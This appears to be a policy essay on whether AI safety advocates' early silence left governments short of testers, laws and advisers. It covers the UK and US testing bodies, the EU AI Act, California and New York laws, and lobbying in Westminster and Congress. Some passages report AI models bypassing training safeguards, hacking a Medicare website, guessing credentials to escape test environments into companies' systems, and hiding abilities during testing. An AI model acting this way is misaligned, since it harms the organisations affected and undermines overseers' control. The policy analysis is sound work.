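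It takes longer to arrange computing power than to hire people. In 2023 Hogarth complained of a "compute divide" between industry and public-sector researchers, and Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer meant to narrow it, did not exist yet. The AI Security Institute says it now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. A government that had ordered machines in 2020 might well have chosen the wrong ones, but it would have had them in time for its first tests.

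Legal powers take even longer to establish. The British institute can test models before release because companies have promised to let it, and a company that withdrew access would not be breaking the law.

Critics' best evidence that the silence hurt continuity comes from the United States. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, starting with staff who were still on probation. At an institute barely a year old, that is almost all the staff. An institute opened in 2017, under Trump's first administration, would have had established staff, an ordinary budget line and perhaps some Republicans who thought of it as theirs. It might have been shut down anyway, but a body that has already survived one change of president is usually harder to weaken than a new one that the previous president created.

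The minister, Michelle Donelan, recruited a doctoral student, Rajkumar, whom Hogarth credited with materially influencing many of the government's bold efforts on frontier AI safety. Hogarth was being kind to a colleague, and Rajkumar arrived when everyone was already excited about ChatGPT. Still, if one informed person inside a department made a difference in 2023, the same person might have made some difference in 2021, for one salary.

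### What governments could test in 2026

The British institute has grown into a serious laboratory. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, and now has more than 100 technical staff. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), a list of the institute's successes written by its director at the time, reports that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute's researchers found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. They also built tests for early signs that a model could replicate itself, tried ways to detect models that hide their abilities during testing, and ran crisis exercises with national security officials.

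In 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, and it also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, according to a list of its recent work. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million. Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in a hurry, but it has outlasted that government and its funding has grown, which is evidence that continuity doesn't require long preparation.

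The American body has had a worse time. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, this was because he had previously worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By November it still had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026). Some people thought the change might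 bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that the White House would water down its findings to please the industry.

Yet the centre has people who understand frontier AI. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI and is about as well qualified as anyone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the administration's restriction of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it, and nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to the centre.

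More staff would help the American centre. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the centre, which had less than a third of the institute's staff. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million a year, but his bill would provide $20 million. However, a larger staff probably would not have changed the Mythos decision, because the officials involved made so little use of the experts they had.

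Europe has the power to test AI models but is short of testers. From 2 August 2026 the AI Office could demand documents and access to models, run its own evaluations, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 at the office. The office had taken about two years to reach the size announced for its first day. Axel Voss, a member of the Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

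None of these bodies is well placed to catch the kind of danger involved in a 2026 breach in Australia. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions that an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website. The site was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, and the government learned of it from OpenAI in September.

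Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it that the company's own model had broken in, but this may not have been a result of the silence. Even if the government had employed many frontier AI researchers, it could still have found out only in September. Testers who examine finished models before release would not have seen this one, because it was still in training. Better monitoring of the website might have caught the intrusion, and a legal duty to report incidents might have brought the news sooner, if OpenAI knew sooner.

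### Would earlier warnings have made the difference?

On the first of the three questions, the critics are right that governments lacked people who understood frontier AI. A department of 1,500 had only one specialist, and the other large Western governments had no frontier testing teams in 2023 either.

Whether speaking up earlier would have given governments these people depends on the country and the date. In 2016 there were few specialists to hire and no general-purpose models worth testing. By 2020, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which was worth testing, and the safety organisations had begun to train people who could do it. I would guess that a determined effort in London between 2020 and 2022 had a reasonable chance of getting a handful of researchers into government, because officials there had already shown some interest in AGI and later proved willing to bend the hiring rules. A similar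 effort in Washington looks unlikely to have worked, because Congress would not fund a proper institute even after ChatGPT, and I can't see why it would have done so earlier.

Nobody has pointed to a dangerous model that went unnoticed before 2024 because a government had no one to test it. The real losses seem to have come later and are harder to see. Britain's first testers had to develop their methods while models were already improving quickly, and the American institute was still new and easy to sideline when a hostile administration arrived. A few more years might have made both stronger. The American testers would also have needed some authority, since by 2026 the government had people who understood frontier AI but made its biggest decisions about it largely without them.

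## Did it leave lawmakers without rules they could build on?

Even if testers find that a model is dangerous, a government can do little about it without legal powers. The law has to define which systems it covers, with a threshold that separates the few dangerous ones from ordinary software. It also has to require companies to report accidents, settle who pays for damage, and give some official the power to demand documents or stop a release. Legislatures can take years to agree on such things. Critics of the early silence say that if worried researchers had been talking to lawmakers in the 2010s, usable drafts of such laws would have existed when ChatGPT arrived.

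The European Union is the best place to check this, because it began working on an AI law well before ChatGPT was released and drafts survive from almost every stage.

### A law about purposes meets a model without one

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by purpose. An algorithm for immigration, education or critical infrastructure counted as high-risk, and its maker would have to show it met safety requirements before selling it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) gives an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI would fall into this category. Most other systems would have few duties.

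The scheme relied on a system's "intended purpose." Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that this idea came from product safety law. It suits a toaster or a program that marks exams, but not GPT-3, which had no particular purpose and which OpenAI had released ten months before the proposal.

Boine and Rolnick trace the mistake to the scandals of the time. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed two years later, over the company's use of Facebook likes to infer personality traits and target voters. COMPAS's developer and Cambridge Analytica both used fairly old statistical methods, and neither called its product AI, but journalists and policymakers increasingly did.

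The Commission's definition of AI changed too. In April 2018 it defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, to achieve goals, a definition that fits today's AI agents rather well. By 2021 it had replaced this with software that used any of several listed techniques, including ordinary statistics, to produce outputs for objectives that humans had set. National governments restored autonomy to the definition in the draft they agreed in December 2022, and the European Parliament kept it in June 2023.

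This is probably the best European evidence for the critics. According to Boine and Rolnick, earlier academic debates heavily influenced the White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission first set out its approach. AI companies were also lobbying the Commission. Meanwhile, people who had spent well over a decade thinking about machines that pursue goals were mostly talking to one another. If a few of them had gone to Brussels in 2018, they might have persuaded officials to keep the older definition. But that is a guess, and they would have been asking officials to worry about machines that hardly existed at a time when courts were already using COMPAS.

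### The people who spoke up before ChatGPT

Part of the safety community did lobby Brussels. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, less than four months after the Act was proposed. FLI wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems, and warned in Wired that leaving them out would let "increasingly transformative technologies" evade scrutiny.

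At first the draft moved the other way. In November 2021 Slovenia was chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and it circulated a text with a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that this article excluded general-purpose systems from the law unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application.

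FLI's president, Max Tegmark, then spoke at a European Parliament hearing in March 2022. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reports that he asked for general-purpose systems to meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements in the draft's Article 15. He warned that exempting them would shift liability from American and Chinese developers to the European companies that used their models. Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, told the hearing that many researchers found the exemption puzzling. Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers bear some responsibility even when they can't foresee every use.

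In May FLI ran a workshop for parliamentary assistants and published another paper, which argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because software spreads to new uses much faster than the EU can pass laws (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI*, 2022). That same month France, which had taken over the chair from Slovenia, deleted Article 52a. The French text extended the Act to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). Their developers would have to manage risks and show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which was close to what Tegmark had requested. Jones (2022) reported this in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* under the heading "France backs major FLI position."

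This is the clearest case before 2023 of a safety organisation asking for a specific legal change and then finding it in a draft. But the evidence that FLI influenced the draft comes mostly from its own newsletters, and France might have changed the text without FLI, since others were working on the same issue. Muller and Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, made much the same argument at the hearing. Ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, argued for duties on developers in an open letter that October, a month before ChatGPT. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is more concerned with corporate power than with extinction, was also working on the subject before ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*.

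FLI also didn't ask anyone in these exchanges to believe in AGI. Tegmark talked about how fast the technology was growing and who would be liable for it. A French official could want an American developer to share the paperwork with a French start-up without having a view on superintelligence. The episode is good evidence that a safety group could get a hearing in 2022, but much weaker evidence of what ministers would have done had FLI told them AGI was coming.

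### Rewriting the Act in 2023

The French draft had already proposed rules for general-purpose systems, although Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers realised there was a gap after ChatGPT came out. Still, most of what the EU now requires of frontier developers dates from 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators that year. Parliament added an article on foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. National governments preferred their own article on general-purpose systems, and a negotiating note from the Council of the EU shows that the two sides had still not agreed late in the year. By then, some eighteen months after its own proposal, France had joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for foundation models.

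The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with rules that were not in the 2021 proposal. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developers of such models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Negotiators could add a chapter within a year because the EU was already considering a bill. Although that bill was built on the wrong idea, it was useful because it was unfinished. If the EU had passed the 2021 text quickly, it would have needed a new proposal to fix the law, and would have been debating that proposal while companies released more models.

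Starting early helped the rest of the law less. The duties on high-risk systems, which were central to the 2021 proposal, have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The general-purpose duties, which were drafted later, have applied since August 2025.

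### What Brussels has been able to enforce

In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to inspect models and fine developers. It can also order a developer to correct a problem, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law had been of some use before August 2026. Developers had to notify the Commission when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models, and the Commission says its AI Office had been holding technical discussions with them since 2025.

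The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to explain their training data and copyright practices. Other requests went to developers that the Commission did not name and concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

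A harder test came in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and into real organisations' computers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google model that entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such attacks (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission pressed both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

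Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI blamed its break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, mainly on an internal research model it had never released. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The companies may well challenge that in court.

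The duty to report incidents has its own gap. TNW notes that if a model behaves in a way nobody intended but no concrete harm follows, there is no obvious deadline for reporting it. OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a German wiki, though nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm. The EU has also shelved a plan for AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for damage.

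The uncertainty about unreleased models goes back to the Commission's choice, before 2021, to rely on product safety law. That law protects people from goods on the market, and a model that stays inside the company isn't on the market. The safety community was unusually well placed to notice this problem, because it had worried for years about systems escaping their makers' control, whether or not they were on sale. But when FLI went to Parliament, it asked for Article 15, which would not have solved the problem. Speaking earlier would have helped here only if somebody had also raised the issue of unreleased models.

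### The United States borrows a law from 1950

The United States had no bill to amend, so President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act to find out what AI companies were building. That Korean War law lets presidents direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the resulting models, and what their safety tests had found. The order used another old law, on international economic emergencies, for its planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud computing.

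Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect these reports. Only Congress could have repealed a statute, but earlier warnings seem unlikely to have produced one. Congress held hearings and forums on AI throughout 2023, when the warnings were as loud as they had ever been, but it passed no law on frontier models that year or in the next two.

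California moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with backing from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and the legislature passed it in August. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

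A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The European Act is weakest on such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature revised it in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027.

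California thus went from its first bill to a working law in about nineteen months, starting from very little, which counts against the view that lawmakers needed a decade's preparation. Still, no American state had such a law for two or three years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier draft might have shortened that period, but Newsom vetoed a finished bill in 2024, so a draft alone may not have been enough.

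Britain still has no comparable rules. During the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. Ignorance can't explain the delay, because British officials had written about AGI in 2021 and had some of the best testers in the world by 2024.

Congress may soon have another chance to pass an AI law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. If the new Congress wants to write a law, it can copy from those in California, New York and the EU, whereas in 2023 Congress had only an unfinished EU bill to look at.

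### What could anyone have drafted in 2017?

The people who kept quiet have a good reply to all this, which is that there was nothing sensible to draft yet.

A survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), shows how recently anyone had gathered concrete proposals. In April and May 2023, the researchers asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI. Fifty-one replied. On average, 85 per cent of them agreed with each practice, and 98 per cent wanted companies to assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits. The researchers knew of no other independent effort to create best practices for such companies, though some groups had started writing them for general-purpose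 models.

That is late for a community that had been discussing AGI for two decades. The percentages also overstate the depth of agreement, since the statements were abstract, as the researchers admit, and half the respondents finished within 11 minutes. Notifying a government before deploying a model was among the five practices with the lowest average support, although more respondents favoured it than opposed it.

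But the survey also helps to explain why the list came so late. Schuett and colleagues drew part of the list from what AI companies were already doing. They describe companies trying different safeguards until best practices emerge, which standards bodies adopt and legislators then write into law, although these steps often overlap. In 2017 no company was selling anything like GPT-4, so there was little practice to learn from.

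Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more general case for waiting. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years, but he thinks most proposals for governing it are premature because "regulation invites path dependency." Rules that come too early may address the wrong danger, measure the wrong thing, or create an agency that interest groups capture, and they are hard to get rid of. For example, nobody yet knows whether future models will learn on the job by keeping enormous amounts of text in view or by continually updating their own weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Ball thinks the two would require completely different approaches to governance.

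The AI Act supports his view to a fair degree. Basing rules on a system's "intended purpose" looked sensible in February 2020, but GPT-3 made it look doubtful four months later, and the EU is still dealing with the consequences. A law from 2017 could easily have been worse. The most famous AI then was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. Lawmakers who took advice from the safety community might have written rules for systems that learn by maximising a score, and later found that those rules fitted chatbots badly.

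Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, makes a narrower complaint, about detailed policies for superintelligence. He writes that people have easily misread these policies and that they "ultimately turned out mostly inapplicable." He gives no examples, so the claim is hard to check, and it doesn't cover AI rules in general. He wants people who understand AI to seek government jobs and keep policymakers well informed before the crisis comes, and he thinks being early "matters a great deal" in the debate about AI and employment. He isn't recommending silence, and a critic of the community's reticence could agree with nearly all of this.

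### Which early ideas would have aged well?

The record only partly supports Ball's argument, which implies that older rules will fit worse. The Commission's 2018 definition of AI has aged better than its 2021 definition, because it described what a system does, while the 2021 definition listed the techniques inside it.

A duty to give notice would also have stayed useful. In 2017 Congress could have turned the White House's recommendation that companies report AI milestones into a legal duty, without any theory of how AGI would work. If AGI had turned out to be a century away, a few companies would have filed some unnecessary reports. The EU now has a similar duty, which gave EU officials a reason to talk to developers a year before they could fine anyone.

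Ball makes an exception for transparency and whistleblower protections because they help in almost any future. That is partly why he supported SB 53 after opposing SB 1047, though he had also become more impressed by what the newest models could do. If that makes these measures safe choices now, they were presumably safe choices in 2019 too. The same goes for liability, which Ball likes because courts can apply a general rule about who pays for harm even in cases involving machines its drafters never imagined.

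Thresholds based on computing power are harder to judge. Any threshold that seemed enormous in 2017 would have covered many ordinary models by 2023. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Ball would rather regulate companies according to how much they spend on research and development. SB 53 partly follows this approach by placing its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a bad threshold does limited damage if officials can change it, and the AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold and add models that fall below it.

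Lawmakers could have had a few modest, durable rules by about 2019: notice of major training runs, reports of accidents, including harmless ones, protection for whistleblowers, and clear liability. It is much less certain that the safety community would have asked for them, since in 2016 its organisations had mostly asked the White House for research money rather than rules.

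## Did it leave officials without safety advisers they trusted?

Critics of the AI safety community's reticence make two complaints. One is that officials had nobody from the community to call when they needed AI explained to them. The other is that officials did know people from the community, but those people had never told them how worried they were. More outreach would have addressed the first complaint, but not the second if the new advisers had been as guarded as the old ones.

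### Who was already inside

The first complaint is mostly wrong about American national security officials. Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before he joined IARPA, which funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, so he was already running it when MIRI and others wrote to the White House about superintelligence in 2016.

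In January 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its analysts wrote for security policymakers about chips, skilled migration and Chinese AI, and much less about extinction. Matheny also served on the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 he took a senior post on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and several CSET colleagues, including Ben Buchanan, also joined the administration. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released, Matheny left to run RAND, a think tank that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s.

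The White House therefore had an adviser from the safety community whom it trusted enough to employ. But Matheny had earned that trust through years of work on intelligence research, forecasting and biological threats. Officials could rely on him on these subjects without learning his views on AGI.

Congress had less help. Open Philanthropy started a technology policy fellowship in 2021, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that it funds, later took over this kind of work. These fellowships place specialists in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks for a limited time, and an outside organisation pays their salaries. Scientific societies have supplied Congress with fellows in this way since the 1970s. But the first of Horizon's own fellows started only in 2023, when ChatGPT was already a major topic in Washington.

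### Reporters find the network

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote catastrophes and away from harms people were already suffering. They also suspected that the licensing rules the network favoured would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the network. In December Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

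These articles are good evidence against the first complaint. People from the safety community had become trusted enough to help write a presidential order.

The advisers' discretion may have made ordinary policy work look like a plot. Their funding was public, since Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Georgetown had announced the $55 million at the time, but it was harder for outsiders to find out what the advisers believed. Suppose a fellow writes a memo about terrorists using AI to design a virus, and a reporter then discovers that the fellow's funder is mainly worried about AI itself killing everyone. The memo would look like a cover story, even if the fellow had written it sincerely.

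That can only be part of the explanation. That same December, Politico also investigated AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in Senate offices with money from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Privately paid staff in Congress attract reporters even when nobody suspects their funders of hiding beliefs about the end of the world.

Later attacks had even less to do with secrecy. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to capture its regulators. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, openly described his fear of the technology. Collin Burns, the ousted director of the American testing centre, had not hidden his past work for Anthropic. More openness in 2019 might have spared the network some bad press in 2023, but it would hardly have won over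 people who objected to the views themselves.

### Is it lying to say less than you believe?

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour belonged to the community, but they made the second complaint more harshly than any journalist. In a 2023 forum post, they described reasoning that they kept hearing from safety researchers and others. These people said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but wasn't feasible, so they would argue for something that was. They thought that voicing an extreme belief would stop others from listening to the feasible proposal, so they would keep the belief to themselves and avoid saying anything strictly false.

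Leahy and Alfour said that people who privately wanted a halt to AI development but publicly asked for less were lying, because this predictably leads listeners to believe something untrue. They also thought it was a bad strategy because it made the few who did call for a halt look like cranks. Leahy and Alfour had often heard that theirs was a minority view and that most of the safety community accepted continued development. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy," in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They believed that many people who praised such policies would have preferred a halt.

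Several readers objected to the word "lying." One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent what they would prefer. Another took iron supplements once a week without mentioning it, which left people with a false belief, though no one would call that a lie. Leahy and Alfour would presumably answer that nobody's survival depends on the supplements. But that would mean silence is only deceptive when the listener needs to know, so the disagreement would be about which officials needed to know what.

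Others doubted that the hidden belief was as common as the post claimed. One commenter who knew the people it criticised said that many of them thought good regulation could bring the risk below 10 per cent without a halt. Paul Christiano, whom the post accused of the "loudest silence," replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, but he thought this would be costly and politically difficult, and that justifying it would take clearer evidence of danger. Leahy and Alfour didn't say how many people they had spoken to and named hardly any of them, so it's impossible to tell how common the belief was.

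One public example is a March 2023 hearing, which Senator Gary Peters ended by asking Matheny what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, then listed measures that would help whether AGI was near or far, such as outside tests and audits, and tracking where large amounts of computing power went. His answer was reasonable, since nobody knew when AGI would arrive. But Peters would not have guessed from it that many people in Matheny's old field thought AI might kill everyone.

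Officials can follow advice without knowing the reasons for it. Seven months later, Biden's order required companies to report their largest training runs. Segerie (2026) thinks such victories are fragile, because nobody can defend a rule that has become inconvenient without knowing what it was for. Trump did revoke the order, but he would very likely have done so no matter how well Biden's staff had understood it.

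### Fifty meetings in Washington

The people who kept quiet were making a prediction, that frank talk about extinction would get them dismissed. Several groups have since tested it.

Akash Wasil, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, went to Washington in May 2023 with the center's knowledge. He emailed congressional staff who handled technology policy and had about 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with fairly junior legislative staff. Halfway through the trip, the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it, and Wasil began to mention it in his meetings.

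According to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, most of the staffers he met didn't laugh at extinction as science fiction, though he had expected them to. They were busy, knew little about AI, and were glad to meet someone who would explain what a language model was. Some said they were worried about machines like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, and were pleased that somebody was working on the problem, but they didn't expect to work on it themselves.

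About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. A few staffers introduced him to a total of two members of Congress. Many staffers asked whether he had a draft bill, and he didn't.

The meetings are weaker evidence for speaking plainly than they first appear. Wasil listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers and rarely made them his main point, which he later regretted. He also warned that congressional staff are paid to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time. He thought he could not have got so many meetings on another subject, because AI was fashionable that spring.

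His account of the safety community is more damaging. One fairly prominent person in AI governance told him outright not to go. Rumours later spread that he had acted on his own, although he had consulted 10 to 20 people first. He found the culture among safety people in Washington "overly protectionistic" towards newcomers, and it discouraged him and his peers from saying directly what they thought.

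The established advisers had a reason for this. If an amateur pitches a licensing scheme badly, the staffer may remember both the idea and the visitor as silly, and a better-prepared group will then struggle to sell the same scheme six months later. Tomasik had urged similar caution a decade earlier, and by 2023 it was holding back a man who had asked widely for advice before he went.

### A hundred signatures in Westminster

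ControlAI, a non-profit whose founder had worked with Leahy at Conjecture, tested frankness on a larger scale in Britain. Its advisers asked politicians to sign a statement with "extinction" in its first sentence. Staffers and MPs who saw the wording early on said nobody would sign it.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes briefings between late 2024 and May 2025 with more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez first looked for politicians with an interest in AI, but found that writing to everyone worked better. About 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, and that even those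 were not very good. One in three of the lawmakers signed.

By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to politicians in person, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the work became easier. In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one about an international moratorium.

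ControlAI then used the same method abroad. Andrea (2026), who leads the organisation, put its total at 279 lawmakers by March 2026, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. He credited its work in Canada, where it had one member of staff, with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings. The witnesses included Andrea, Leahy, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI.

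All these figures come from ControlAI, and the only detailed outside assessment, by lgonza (2026) and a co-author, isn't really independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they got part of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft, all of which they disclose. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 from more than 160 meetings, the work of about three full-time staff who began with no contacts in Parliament. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 per cent signed.

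lgonza compares this with eight other British campaigns and puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed. The comparison depends on whom one counts. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, has won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or some 45 a year, and ControlAI's rate is about twice that. But only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sit in Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so it had won over roughly 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12. It had a famous cause, sympathetic newspapers and Boris Johnson, so ControlAI's result is still impressive for a subject that most MPs had never considered.

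Signatories also committed to less than the word "extinction" suggests. The statement's first sentence reports what scientists and company heads have said about extinction, but the signatories themselves ask the government to deliver its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. That was already Labour's policy, so a Labour MP could sign without breaking with the party. People who agree to a 45-minute briefing on AI are also probably more curious about it than people who ignore the email, so the conversion rate is weak evidence about the rest of Parliament.

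It is unclear whether these politicians came to trust ControlAI as an adviser. García Martínez held just over 150 meetings in all, so only about ten were follow-ups. But some supporters evidently went further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote.

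lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But ministers could also get specialist advice on the dangers of AI from the AI Security Institute, which had dozens of technical staff. Backbenchers and peers, who might have no researcher at all, were the ones who needed outside advisers to visit them.

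### How few officials have had the conversation

The reception was warm, but very few people do this work. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank whose job is to hold such conversations, and he tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He says at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums did not know that serious people think there is a big problem.

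The United States Congress was further along. By the summer of 2026, 40 members, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023. Segerie adds that the number doubles every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent, because a handful doubling at that rate for more than three years would have grown to include most or all members, so growth must have been much slower for part of the period. He counts about three members who push for safety even when doing so is against their own interests.

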